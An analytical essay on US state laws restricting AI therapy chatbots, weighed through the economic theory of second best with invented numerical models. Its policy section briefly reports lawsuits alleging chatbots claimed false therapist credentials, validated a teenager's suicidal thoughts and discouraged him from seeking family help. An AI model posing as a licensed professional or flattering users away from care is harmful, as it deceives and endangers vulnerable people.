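# AI safety rules where health care, legal aid and schools already fail people

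## The services that fail and the rules that limit AI in them

Governments, professional bodies, school districts and AI companies all limit what AI systems may do in medicine, law and teaching. Some rules forbid an AI system to act as a therapist, some require a licensed person to approve its work, and others require only a notice that the user is talking to a machine. Most of these rules rest on the unstated assumption that a competent professional is available instead. Often there is none, or the professional charges more than the person can pay or does the job badly.

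Carol, an invented example, is a 52-year-old school bus driver in a rural county in southern Illinois. Since her husband died, she has woken at three most nights with her heart racing. The only practice within an hour's drive that accepts her insurance has closed its waiting list. She can use a chatbot on her phone at that hour, and it may calm her. It may also flatter her, miss a heart condition, or become a reason never to call anyone. If a good therapist could see her this week, she would lose little from a rule that kept chatbots out of therapy, and the rule might protect her. Should the same rule apply when no therapist can see her?

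The answer depends on what she would actually get without the AI, which could be a professional, a web search, a friend or nothing. Economists use "first best" for the outcome when every condition is met, and "second best" for the best outcome possible when some condition cannot be met. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that the rules that suit the first best are not, in general, the right rules for the second best.

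### Who goes without help

The Health Resources and Services Administration, the US agency that maps shortages of health workers, counted 137 million people in mental health shortage areas as of December 2025, according to Psychiatric Times' *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (2026). That is about two in five US residents, but it includes many who need no therapist and some who have one, and it leaves out anyone in a well-staffed city who cannot pay. A 2021 population study is closer to Carol's position. It found that nearly half of US adults with mental health needs reported barriers to care, including money, stigma and a lack of providers. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites the study in *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), its analysis of a bill on AI in therapy.

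In *The Justice Gap* (2022), the Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money to legal aid offices, estimated that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affected their lives. These include evictions, debts, custody disputes and lost benefits, for which US law mostly gives people no right to a publicly funded lawyer.

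Many children do not learn to read well at school. The World Bank, UNESCO and their partners estimated in *The State of Global Learning Poverty* (2022) that 70% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries could not read and understand a simple text, up from 57% before the pandemic. The 70% comes from a simulation of the effects of school closures, so it is less certain than the earlier figure. Richer countries do better, but 40% of US fourth-graders scored below "Basic" in reading on the 2024 National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government test.

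A failing institution is a service that leaves many people in need without adequate help, for reasons the AI regulator cannot soon change. For example, the Illinois department that enforces the state's AI therapy law can fine a chatbot company, but it cannot open a clinic in a county that lacks one. Licensing boards are harder to classify because they decide who may practise, and so may be responsible for part of the shortage. Failure also varies by place, since a profession can serve one suburb well and be missing from a county two hours south, while the same state law covers both.

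The figures above have different causes. Carol's county has too few therapists. A tenant facing eviction in a city full of lawyers cannot afford to hire one; in the Legal Services Corporation's survey, nearly half of the low-income people who had not sought legal help gave cost as a reason. A ten-year-old who goes to class every day and still cannot read has a teacher at no charge but is not learning from the lessons, whether the cause is the teaching, the language of instruction or hunger.

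The reason a service fails matters when a rule requires a professional to check the AI's work. If therapists are scarce, checking leaves them less time for patients. A tenant who couldn't afford a lawyer may not be able to afford the checker's fee either. In a bad school, the person checking may not be good enough to do it well.

### Why legislators stepped in

The restrictions are a response to serious complaints. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense use of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother's lawsuit, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, alleges that a chatbot there falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. The parents of a Texas boy with autism allege that a fictional psychologist on the same app fed his resentment of them until he became violent. In a third suit, the family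 of Adam Raine, who was 16, alleges that ChatGPT, a general assistant not sold as a therapist, validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from turning to his relatives.

These are allegations in court filings, and lawsuits cannot show how often such things happen. They did supply the legal theory that the licensing laws that stop unqualified people from posing as psychologists should also apply to chatbots. The American Psychological Association made this argument in a December 2024 letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. State legislators took a similar approach. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) notes that the bans that followed mostly rest on the states' power to license mental health professionals.

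### Five kinds of restriction

A restriction is any limit on AI help, whoever imposes it. Five kinds are in use, and a single law often combines several.

The bluntest rule is a ban. In September 2026, the two largest US school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, which produces text and images. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, Education Week reported that month in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. A district can remove a tool from classrooms much more easily than from students' phones at home, so the bans may most affect children who had the tool only at school.

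Rules that require human sign-off let AI do some of the work and make a person responsible for it. Illinois, for example, lets AI draft a treatment plan only if a licensed professional approves it, as Lopopolo (2026) explains in *U.S. states are all over the map*.

A licence reserves certain work for people who have met the state's requirements, and doing that work without one is unauthorized practice. These rules are much older than AI. California forbids anyone to practise medicine, psychology or clinical counselling without a licence, and US states have equivalent rules for law. In general, someone who is not a lawyer may give a tenant a blank court form but may not tell her which defence to raise. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI under the state's Medical Practice Act after an investigator posing as a patient talked to a chatbot named "Emilie". By Lopopolo's account, the chatbot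 presented itself as a psychiatrist, gave a licence number that the state calls invalid and offered to assess whether medication might help.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from indicating or implying, in their advertising or in how they work, that a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice. The ban also covers the use of protected titles. The law restricts these claims but not the conversations themselves. It is unclear how well it works. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (August 2026) described a chatbot character named "Psychologist", a title that California reserves for licence-holders. Anyone could reach the character within a few clicks, and it presented itself as an expert in empathy and answered anxious messages with reassurance.

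Disclosure rules are less restrictive. Utah's HB 452 of March 2025 lets mental health chatbots operate if they identify themselves as AI before the first use, again when a week has passed since the user's last visit, and whenever the user asks. Disclosure barely reduces access, but it protects users only to the extent that knowing they are talking to a machine changes what they do.

A guardrail is a limit that the developer builds into the model or app, such as a refusal, a caution or a pointer to a helpline. Companies set many of these themselves. The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up* (2025) reported that some therapy apps have even blocked every user in states with bans. Legislators have begun to require some guardrails. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions, the bots that act as a friend or romantic partner, to detect signs of self-harm and direct the user to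 a crisis hotline. Tobey, Carr and Atleson count twelve states with laws on such products in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026), and nine of those laws take effect in 2027. Most of the laws require crisis protocols, disclosure and safeguards for minors.

### What the state therapy laws forbid

Published counts of the states that ban AI therapy disagree. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026), published on 10 November 2026, named Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Two weeks earlier, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) had listed six states with laws aimed at AI therapy, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. Lopopolo also lists six, but only three of them are on Moen's list, and MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) lists five as of April.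 Comparing the laws themselves resolves most of the disagreement.

| State | Main rule | Timing | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | AI may not hold therapy conversations, make therapeutic decisions on its own or read clients' emotions; treatment plans need a licensed professional's sign-off | Signed August 2025 | Ruder, Moen, Lopopolo, MultiState |
| Nevada | AI providers may not offer chatbots built to deliver mental health care, or claim that a chatbot can deliver it | Signed June 2025 | Ruder, Moen, Lopopolo, MultiState |
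| Vermont | AI may not deliver mental health services independently | In force 17 June 2026 | Ruder, Moen |
| Tennessee | Nobody may develop or deploy AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional | In force 1 July 2026 | Ruder, Moen, MultiState |
| Maine | Offering AI therapy without a licensed professional is an unfair trade practice | In force 29 July 2026 | Ruder |
| Colorado | No AI therapy chatbots; limits on therapists' own use of AI | In force 12 August 2026 | Ruder |
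| Rhode Island | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy, and they may not leave decisions or treatment plans to AI | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Ruder, Moen |
| Utah | Chatbots may operate, with disclosure and limits on the use and sale of users' data | Signed March 2025 | Moen, Lopopolo, MultiState |
| New York | Companion bots may operate, with crisis detection and regular reminders that they are machines | In force 5 November 2025 | Lopopolo |

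Utah regulates AI therapy but doesn't ban it, so it belongs on Moen's list but not Ruder's. Moen includes only laws he could read on an official source, which may be why Colorado and Maine are missing. Lopopolo counts states that have acted in any way, and two of his six, Texas and Pennsylvania, passed no new law. Instead, the Texas attorney general opened a consumer protection investigation into Meta and Character.AI, and Pennsylvania went to court. MultiState's map predates the laws Colorado, Rhode Island and Vermont enacted in June. It probably includes Idaho, its fifth state, because of a chatbot law that protects minors.

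Even the seven-state list mixes two kinds of law. Tennessee's, according to a summary by Becker's Behavioral Health, forbids AI from posing as a qualified professional, so a chatbot there could apparently have the same 3 a.m. conversation with Carol as long as it never claimed a qualification. The other six states bar AI from doing therapy on its own. Five of those bans are in force in early December 2026, and Rhode Island's has yet to take effect.

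Illinois has one of the most detailed laws limiting AI in therapy. Under the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), no person or company may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy or psychotherapy services", including through internet-based AI, without a licensed professional. Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but recording or transcribing a session requires the client's specific written permission. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The act doesn't cover pastoral counselling, peer support or apps sold purely as self-help.

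Nevada's fines are higher, up to $15,000, and its law also covers public schools. School staff may use AI to tidy their notes, but not to judge from a student's words whether the student is in crisis. This could protect students from an AI's wrong guess, but it also means that a counsellor with too many students has to find the urgent cases without that help.

California nearly joined these states. SB 903 passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0 at the end of August 2026, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). The final text would have barred anyone from advertising psychotherapy by companion chatbot (GovBuddy, *SB 903*, 2026). It would also have barred AI from diagnosing, making therapeutic decisions, detecting emotions or judging how urgently someone needed care, unless a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. A chatbot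 could have held therapy conversations without such review only if the Food and Drug Administration had cleared it for that use and it met federal health privacy rules. The June draft would have banned emotion detection and independent decisions by AI outright, but later amendments replaced this ban with a requirement for professional approval.

The bill's backers knew about the shortage. Senator Steve Padilla's office announced the bill's passage in *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, which also said that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers. The co-sponsors were three professional and provider associations and a health workers' union. Such groups know what good therapy looks like, and many of their members also earn a living from it. Opponents included the state's hospital and medical associations and technology and business groups.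 The veto leaves California with AB 489, its older licensing laws and a companion-chatbot law.

If Carol uses an app sold as therapy, its maker must involve a licensed professional or stop offering it in Illinois. If she uses a general assistant, she will probably notice no change, since many of the state laws do not cover chatbots not explicitly marketed for therapy, as The Star noted. A ban on the therapy app could therefore move people to another option, which may be better or worse.

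Federal rules have already contributed to the closure of a tested mental health app. Woebot, built by psychologists, delivered cognitive behavioural therapy through pre-scripted replies and lowered depression and anxiety over two weeks in a small trial with 70 college students. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it closed in 2025, when it served roughly 1.5 million people, because of trouble with the Food and Drug Administration's marketing authorization and competition from general models such as ChatGPT. ChatGPT, the product in the Raine family's lawsuit, stayed on the market. The companion laws may cover some general assistants, depending on each state's definition. California's law covers, with exceptions, systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations.

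## The second-best theorem and its limits

A rule that is sensible on its own can leave people worse off, as federal rules may have done by contributing to Woebot's closure. Economists had known of such problems in taxes and tariffs for decades before Lipsey and Lancaster gave them a general treatment in 1956.

Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, compares Lipsey's and Lancaster's accounts of how the theorem came about. Lipsey remembered noticing that writers on customs unions, groups of countries that drop the tariffs between them, kept finding the same result in different settings. By his account, Lancaster wrote a general proof that afternoon. The article was printed with many errors, and both men later republished the corrected version, Lipsey and Lancaster (1973), *The General Theory of Second Best*. They took the name "second best" from James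 Meade's book *Trade and Welfare*.

Gradoz gives the example of promising friends your chocolate cake and finding, halfway through making it, that you have no chocolate. Following the rest of the recipe won't give you the next best dessert, and you would do better to buy a cake. This example is easy to accept because a chocolate cake without chocolate is obviously spoilt. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, points out that the theorem also covers less obvious cases, where each small step away from the best outcome makes things only slightly worse, so getting as close to it as possible looks safe.

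### The proof

An economy makes n goods in amounts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. F(x₁, …, xₙ) measures people's welfare when they have those amounts. The equation Φ(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 describes the limit on production. Every combination of goods that uses up the available labour and materials satisfies it, so making more of one good means making less of another. The task is to find the combination with the highest F within that limit.

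Write Fᵢ for the welfare people gain from a little more of good i, and Φᵢ for the resources that a little more of it takes. At the best combination, for every good,

Fᵢ − λΦᵢ = 0.

Here λ (lambda) is the welfare that one more unit of resources would bring, and it is the same for every good. If it weren't, moving resources from one good to another would raise welfare. Dividing the equation for good i by the equation for good n removes λ:

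Fᵢ/Fₙ = Φᵢ/Φₙ, for every i from 1 to n − 1.

Good n serves only as a unit of comparison, so suppose it is bread. The left side is the number of loaves people would give up for one more unit of good i. The right side is the number of loaves the economy must give up to produce that unit. If people would give up two loaves for a bag of apples, and producing the bag means making only one fewer loaf, the economy should grow more apples. At the first best, no such improvement remains.

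Now suppose that good 1 is apples, that a monopolist sells them at k times what they cost to produce, and that the government cannot stop this. People stop buying apples when a bag is worth no more to them than its price, so

F₁/Fₙ = kΦ₁/Φₙ, with k not equal to 1.

If k is 1.5, one more bag of apples would be worth half as much again as it costs, yet nobody grows it. What should the government do about the other goods, which it can still control? Lipsey and Lancaster treated the monopolist's equation as a second limit and maximised F again. The condition for each good becomes

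Fᵢ − βΦᵢ − μHᵢ = 0.

β (beta) replaces λ and has the same meaning. μ (mu) measures how strongly the monopolist's equation holds welfare down, and it is zero if the equation does no harm. Hᵢ is the amount by which a little more of good i changes the gap between the two sides of that equation:

Hᵢ = (FₙF₁ᵢ − F₁Fₙᵢ)/Fₙ² − k(ΦₙΦ₁ᵢ − Φ₁Φₙᵢ)/Φₙ².

The double subscripts stand for interactions between goods. F₁ᵢ, for instance, is the change in the value of an extra bag of apples when people have a little more of good i. It is negative if good i is pears, which people eat instead of apples, and positive if good i is pastry for apple pie. Dividing by the equation for bread once more gives

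Fᵢ/Fₙ = (Φᵢ/Φₙ) × [1 + μHᵢ/(βΦᵢ)] ÷ [1 + μHₙ/(βΦₙ)].

This is the old condition multiplied by an extra factor. The factor equals 1 if μ is zero or if Hᵢ/Φᵢ equals Hₙ/Φₙ. Otherwise, the old condition no longer gives the best result for good i, although the government could still meet it.

Lancaster's own illustration had three sectors: a competitive one, a monopoly the government can't control and a monopoly it regulates. He found that the regulated firm should generally charge more than its costs. In the fruit market, that means raising the price of pears so that some buyers go back to apples, which people were eating too few of.

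### Why the theorem gives no direction

A partial fix, which corrects one fault in a system but leaves connected faults in place, may raise or lower welfare, depending on the interactions inside Hᵢ. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, shows this with his customs-union example. A small country makes one good and imports two others at fixed world prices. It cannot change the tariff on one of the imports, so the problem is to find the best tariff on the other.

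Suppose a country makes wine and imports beer and one other good, and the tariff on beer is fixed. The tariff raises the price of beer, so people drink too much wine and too little beer. If the other import is cider, which people drink in place of either, a tariff on cider moves some of them to beer, which helps, and others to wine, which does harm. The best cider tariff balances these effects and lies between zero and the beer tariff. If the other import is a cheese that people eat with wine, a high tariff on cheese makes wine less attractive, and the best one is higher than the beer tariff. If it is pretzels, which people eat with beer, the best tariff is negative, so the government should subsidise pretzels because people buy more beer when pretzels are cheaper.

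Lipsey later put numbers on the cider case in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*. The three goods cost the same to produce, and consumers spend a third of their budget on each. If beer has a 10% tariff that cannot be removed, the best tariff on cider is 4.8%. Abolishing a cider tariff of up to 9.8% lowers welfare, although free trade in cider would be best if beer had no tariff either. The losses in this example are small. With no cider tariff, welfare is about 0.10% below its level under full free trade, and with the best cider tariff it is about 0.08% below. The damage grows with the beer tariff. In a similar model in Lipsey (2012), *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, beer has a 100% tariff, and abolishing a cider tariff of up to 61% lowers welfare.

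Economists have looked for safe rules of thumb, such as cutting the highest tariff first. This rule works in the cider case but fails in the cheese case, where cutting the cheese tariff to the level of the beer tariff does harm.

So the theorem is not an argument for deregulation. Lipsey's favourite example of bad advice is itself deregulation, telling a poor country to abolish its sugar subsidies when subsidised American sugar will then destroy the industry and its workers will stay unemployed. A shortage of therapists can likewise be a reason for either looser or stricter rules on chatbots. If a chatbot does part of a therapist's job, the shortage is a reason to relax the rules, since Carol has more to gain from one than a woman with a therapist does. But if a chatbot is safe only when a doctor is there to catch its mistakes, the shortage is a reason for stricter rules, because a chatbot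 that overlooks a heart condition is more dangerous to someone whom no doctor will examine.

### Faults that leave other rules intact

Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston pointed out in 1965 that first-best rules still hold in any part of the economy that has no connection with the faulty part. Suppose F and Φ are separable, meaning that each is a sum of separate terms, one for each good, so that having more of one good never changes the value or cost of another. The interaction terms between different goods are then zero, and so is Hᵢ for every good except apples and bread, the two in the monopolist's equation. The first-best condition therefore still holds between any two of the remaining goods, such as shoes and lamps.

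Lipsey accepted the point but knew of few, if any, real cases of separability. Arnold Harberger, a leading figure in applied welfare economics, had argued in 1971 that a new policy touches only a few markets with serious faults, so an economist can check those and ignore the rest. Lipsey thought close to 100% of economic activity had some such fault, because most firms set their own prices, information is patchy and governments intervene in many markets. They disagreed about the facts, and neither settled the question with measurements. The connection between AI therapy and the broken service is hard to deny, since people who can't find a therapist have the most reason to try a chatbot.

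The theorem applies when a fault distorts the rate at which people trade one good for another, as a monopolist's markup does. Wiens shows that a ceiling on the amount of one good has milder effects. If the economy can't produce more than a certain quantity of apples, the equation for apples gains an extra term, but the equations for all other goods keep their form. The best amounts still change, but in expected ways.

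In a county with three therapists and no way to recruit a fourth, the supply of therapists is fixed. The rule for weighing a chatbot's safety against its reach keeps the same form there, but it gives a different answer because reaching one more person is worth more where most people have nobody to see. A city full of lawyers who charge well above the cost of their work is closer to the monopolist's market, and there the optimality conditions for related services may all need to change.

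### What to do when you know too little

Few governments could calculate any of this. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that when they can't, they should still follow the first-best rules. He called a situation "third best" when it combines faults nobody can remove with a lack of information. He paid most attention to the extreme case, "informational poverty", in which a policymaker has no idea whether the faults elsewhere mean she should set a rule higher or lower.

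His argument needs one assumption, that each further step away from the best setting does more damage than the step before. Suppose the loss equals the square of the distance. Cider has no tariff, and the policymaker knows that faults elsewhere have moved the best setting to either a 4% tariff or a 4% subsidy, with equal chances. If she leaves the tariff at zero, the loss is 16 in both cases. If she sets a 2% tariff, the loss is 4 if the best setting is the tariff and 36 if it is the subsidy. That averages 20, so she does better on average by leaving cider alone.

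In his 2012 reply, Lipsey accepted Ng's arithmetic but denied that it favours first-best rules. Ng's policymaker starts from a market that already follows the first-best rule. A real policymaker starts with some existing tariff, perhaps 10%, in an economy that was never at its best, and doesn't know whether 10% is too high or too low. By the same arithmetic, she should leave it at 10%, so on Lipsey's view Ng's argument supports the status quo.

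Lipsey also attacked the assumption that each tax increase does more harm than the last, but this objection is weaker than his point about the starting position. He is right that if the assumption held without limit, a high enough tax on peanuts would drive the whole community's welfare to zero, so at some point further increases must do less and less harm. But in his own three-good example, that point comes only at a tax of about 106%, a rate he conceded was "of little practical value".

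Ng answered in *Theory of third best* (2017) that he had never tried to refute the second-best theorem and that both theories are valid if economists interpret them properly. He also argued against Lipsey that a government should tax a factory's smoke even if it knows nothing about how the tax will affect faults in the rest of the economy. Lipsey agreed about the tax, but replied in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* (2017) that the factory is not a case of informational poverty, because everyone knows that less smoke is better.

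In their joint *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, Lipsey and Ng agree that both theories are formally correct. Lipsey thinks Ng's rule applies only where the first-best rule is already in force, while Ng thinks it applies everywhere. Their disagreement comes from the policymaker's starting guess. Under Ng's assumption about damage, the safest setting is the middle of the range the policymaker thinks possible. Ng puts that middle at the first-best rule and Lipsey puts it at whatever exists now, and a policymaker who knows nothing has no reason to prefer either.

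The choice of default matters for a new technology. Chatbots were in wide use before any state had a law on AI therapy. A legislator who knew nothing more would leave them alone under Lipsey's default, while under Ng's she would adopt the rule that suits a working mental health service. But legislators usually know more. They can look up which counties lack therapists and find out what people there do instead. That is often enough to tell whether a rule should be stricter or looser, even if it doesn't show by how much.

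### Imaginary boxes and practical judgment

In *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, Richard Wagner rejects the whole approach, arguing that economists who use it are filling imaginary boxes. In his view, the theorem belongs to a model that may be useful on a blackboard, but public questions call for plausible reasoning, which a proof can't supply. Other critics, among them the economist Karla Hoff, have asked why the original fault can't be corrected. If a government can adjust every other price to allow for a monopoly, why can't it deal with the monopoly?

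Lipsey concedes much to Wagner. No one has a model of a whole economy with all its actual faults, so no one can compute either the first best or the second best. Lipsey says that he and Lancaster always meant the theorem as a warning against applying first-best rules one at a time and expecting an improvement. That warning doesn't depend on filling any boxes. Lipsey answers Hoff that a government can remove some faults but never all of them at once, so any fix it makes is partial.

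His practical advice is to look for improvements in particular places, with a narrower goal than the welfare of a whole society. An economist can work out the cheapest way to cut emissions by a set amount, or which of two farm programmes is better, then compare the prediction with what happens. Cost-benefit analysis is the best-developed tool for this, and Boadway (2017), in *Second-Best Theory*, credits Harberger's work with bringing second-best analysis into it. Its main device is the shadow price, which values something at its worth to society when the market price doesn't reflect that. For instance, hiring a man who would otherwise be unemployed costs society less than his wage. An hour with a chatbot should be valued the same way, since its worth depends on what the user would have had without it.

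Lipsey admits that much of the work is still judgment. To keep people from using that judgment to justify anything they like, he starts with a presumption in favor of competitive markets. He considers them the best system known for allocating resources, so anyone who wants to depart from them should have to give persuasive reasons. For him, that rules out massive permanent tariffs but allows a carefully designed tariff with an end date to protect a new industry. Someone who trusts professional licensing as much as Lipsey trusts markets could start with a presumption in favor of licensing, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing between the two. But if the theorem is right, neither of them can argue that a rule must be right in a system with faults because it would be right in one without them.

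### From tariffs to principles and safety rules

The proof doesn't require the amounts to be goods or F to be economic welfare. Lipsey and Lancaster noted in passing that the theorem covers every problem of getting the most of something within limits. Wiens uses this generality to argue that it applies to some political principles, namely those that set the right balance between values. Many political philosophers had accepted that the theorem applies to institutions and policies but held that it doesn't affect the underlying principles.

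In his model, a society's worth is the product of its freedom, equality and security, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and more of one means less of another. The ideal society has freedom at about 0.67 and equality and security at about 0.76. He then supposes circumstances force the ratio of freedom to security to twice what the ideal formula gives. In the best society still possible, freedom rises to 0.8, and the ideal balance between freedom and equality is no longer the right one.

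The illustration is weaker than the general argument. His two ideal balances are the same equation: freedom equals twice the square of equality times security. A society that breaks one also breaks the other, so it has no choice left to make. The theorem doesn't depend on this example, and with less symmetrical formulas the society would have a real choice. Others have since used the same model outside economics and politics. *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, for example, extends it to how inquirers should divide up their work.

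This generality allows the theorem to apply to safety rules. F can stand for the good that AI and human help do together, minus the harm. The amounts can include therapists' hours, a chatbot's reach and the strictness of the rule on it, while Φ can stand for the limits of money, staff and technology. The proof relies on small changes in these amounts, so it suits a rule that a regulator can tighten by degrees better than an outright ban. Anyone using the theorem must also show that the fault distorts a balance, as the monopolist's markup does, rather than just capping an amount.

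The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, thinks the theorem doesn't rule out trying to get close to an ideal that is out of reach. He observes that Lipsey and Lancaster proved something about ratios, and only for things that interact. If we instead describe each outcome by the things that are good in themselves, and if the value of each adds to the total independently and more of each is always better, then the best outcome we can reach is plausibly also the one closest to the ideal. The ingredients of a cake don't meet these conditions, because flour and chocolate matter only for what they make together.

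Licences and sign-off requirements fail this test too. They are means, and their worth depends on whether a competent person holds the licence or signs. The ends in Carol's case are that she sleeps and that somebody notices if her racing heart has a physical cause. If no licensed therapist can see her, a rule that only licensed therapists may help her brings her no closer to either, unless the chatbot would do her more harm than having no help.

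## A worked model of an AI safety rule

A small model can show how strict a rule on chatbots should be in Carol's county, and whether a well-served suburb should have the same rule, given numbers for what a chatbot and a therapist are worth. The numbers here are invented, so they can illustrate how the best rule changes with circumstances but not how strict any real rule should be.

Competent human help is worth 10 points to a person, and no help is worth 0. Strictness, s, runs from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (a ban). A rule of strictness s lets the AI reach a share 1 − s of the people who would like to use it, and each user gets b + 4s points more than they would from no help. Here b is the worth of an unrestricted AI, so if b is 2, users get 2 points with no rule and nearly 6 under a very strict one. Some users would have had human help if the AI didn't exist. Their share is a, and since each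 of them gives up 10 points, the average user gives up 10a. Spread over everyone who would like to use the AI, the gain per person is

(1 − s)(b + 4s − 10a).

Tightening the rule slightly has two effects. The people who still have the AI, a share 1 − s, each gain 4 points per unit of strictness. The people who lose it each forgo b + 4s − 10a. The best rule is the one at which these effects balance:

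4(1 − s) = b + 4s − 10a, so s = (4 − b + 10a)/8.

If the formula gives more than 1, the best rule is a ban, and if it gives less than 0, the best choice is no rule at all. With b = 2, the results are:

| Share of users who would otherwise have human help (a) | Best strictness (s) | People the AI reaches | Worth of the AI to each user | Gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 75% | 3.0 | 2.25 |
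| 0.1 | 0.375 | 62.5% | 3.5 | 1.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.625 | 37.5% | 4.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 12.5% | 5.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 or more | 1 (a ban) | 0% | – | 0 |

The rows differ only in the actual alternative to the AI, and that difference moves the best rule from a light restriction to a ban.

### Two ways to get the rule wrong

Suppose 10,000 people in Carol's county would like to use a chatbot, and only one in ten would otherwise see a therapist. If a legislator copies the ban that suits a place with plenty of therapists, the county loses out on 1.56 points per person, or about 15,600 points. Giving a good therapist to 1,560 people who now have no help would gain the county as much.

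The opposite mistake is to apply the light rule, s = 0.25, which is best where nobody has an alternative, in a suburb where a = 0.5. There, 7,500 of 10,000 people use the chatbot. Half of them have no other help and gain 3 points each. The other half give up a therapist worth 10 points for a chatbot worth 3 and lose 7 each. The suburb is 15,000 points worse off than under a ban, or 1.5 points per person.

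The two mistakes cause the same loss, 1.56 per person, compared with the best rule for each place. In this model, the loss from a wrong rule is four times the square of its distance from the best one, and both rules miss by 0.625. Ng assumed this kind of loss in his argument about third best. A rule whose strictness is off by 0.1 causes a loss of only 0.04 per person, so rough estimates are good enough to avoid the large losses.

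If one state law has to cover both places and their populations are equal, the best rule is 0.625. It yields 1.31 per person in the county and loses 0.19 per person in the suburb, for an average of 0.56, compared with 0.81 under separate rules.

### When a poor service calls for a strict rule

So far the AI has been better than nothing. Now suppose that an unrestricted chatbot does harm (b = −3), perhaps because its flattery discourages people from seeking care, and that nobody has an alternative (a = 0). The best strictness is 0.875, the same as in the suburb, and the gain per person is again only 0.06. Users do better than they would with no help only when strictness is above 0.75, and by then the rule has shut out three-quarters of people. A regulator who loosened the rule because the county had no therapists would make the county worse off.

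The formula depends on b and a only through b − 10a, so the same rule can suit an AI that harms people with no other help and a useful AI that draws people away from good therapists. The two quantities may also move together, since b could be lower where a is low and no doctor is there to catch the AI's mistakes. If b were −3 and a were 0 in her county, while b were 2 and a were 0.5 in the suburb, b − 10a would be −3 in both places and one law would suit both.

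### Damage to the human service

AI may also weaken the service itself. A county might decline to replace a retiring therapist because residents have chatbots, or young teachers might never learn to explain fractions. Let D be the loss of this kind for each AI user. The gain per person becomes

(1 − s)(b + 4s − 10a − D),

and the best strictness becomes (4 − b + 10a + D)/8. With b = 2 and a = 0.1, a D of 2 raises the best strictness from 0.375 to 0.625 and cuts the gain from 1.56 to 0.56. A regulator who overlooked D and kept the rule at 0.375 would gain only 0.31.

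D can also be negative. If chatbots take over mild cases and therapists have more time for serious ones, each chatbot user slightly improves the service, and a D of −1 lowers the best strictness to 0.25. A fixed loss per user is crude, since one person using a chatbot will not close a clinic but several thousand might. The damage could also take years to appear, whereas a regulator can find out today how many users have a therapist.

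### What a regulator has to estimate

To use the model, a regulator needs a, b and D. The usual evaluation, which compares a chatbot with a good professional, provides none of them.

Users' own reports are a starting point for estimating a, though people may be poor judges of what they would have done without the AI. A better test is whether visits to professionals rise after a ban takes effect. The share of residents who have a therapist is a poor measure of a, because someone who sees a therapist on Tuesdays and talks to a chatbot at 3 a.m. has not replaced one with the other. To estimate b, researchers would need to compare people who have the AI with similar people who have no help, in places where nobody is there to catch the AI's mistakes. Estimating D requires records of staffing, budgets, waiting lists and skills over several years, from places where AI use grew quickly and places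 where it did not.

The model also assumes that *a* is the same at every level of strictness, but some rules would change it. A requirement for human sign-off usually adds a fee. People who could have paid a therapist can pay the fee, but the others drop out, so *a* rises among the remaining users and strict rules do worse than the formula implies.

Two other assumptions are that making the rule stricter always reduces the number of users and always makes the AI safer. These deserve more suspicion, because economists and computer scientists have published models in which they fail.

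### When a minimum standard brings in more people

In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland built a model of quacks and licensing, summarised step by step on the blog Healthcare Economist. In the model, practitioners know how good they are but clients can't tell, so everyone charges the same fee, which reflects average quality. The best practitioners could earn more elsewhere, so they leave. Average quality falls, the fee falls with it, and more good practitioners leave.

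An example with invented numbers shows what a minimum standard does to this market. Imagine 100 therapists whose quality, q, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each can serve one client. A client values a session at $10 + $150q, and a therapist of quality q could earn $100q in another job. With no standard, everyone up to some quality q* stays, the average quality is q*/2, and the market settles where the fee equals what the best remaining therapist could earn elsewhere:

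10 + 150 × (q*/2) = 100q*, so q* = 0.4.

At first, 40 therapists work for a fee of $40, all of them from the bottom of the quality range. The state then bars anyone with a quality below 0.2. The average quality of those who remain is higher, so clients pay more, which brings back better therapists and raises the average again. Eventually all 80 therapists above the standard work for a fee of $100, and twice as many clients get help, which is also better. The total gain, meaning what the sessions are worth to clients minus what the therapists could have earned elsewhere, rises from $800 to $3,200.

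A standard of 0.5 is too strict. Everyone who meets it was already practising under the standard of 0.2, so the increase only removes therapists. Fifty remain, thirty clients lose their sessions, and the total gain drops to $2,375.

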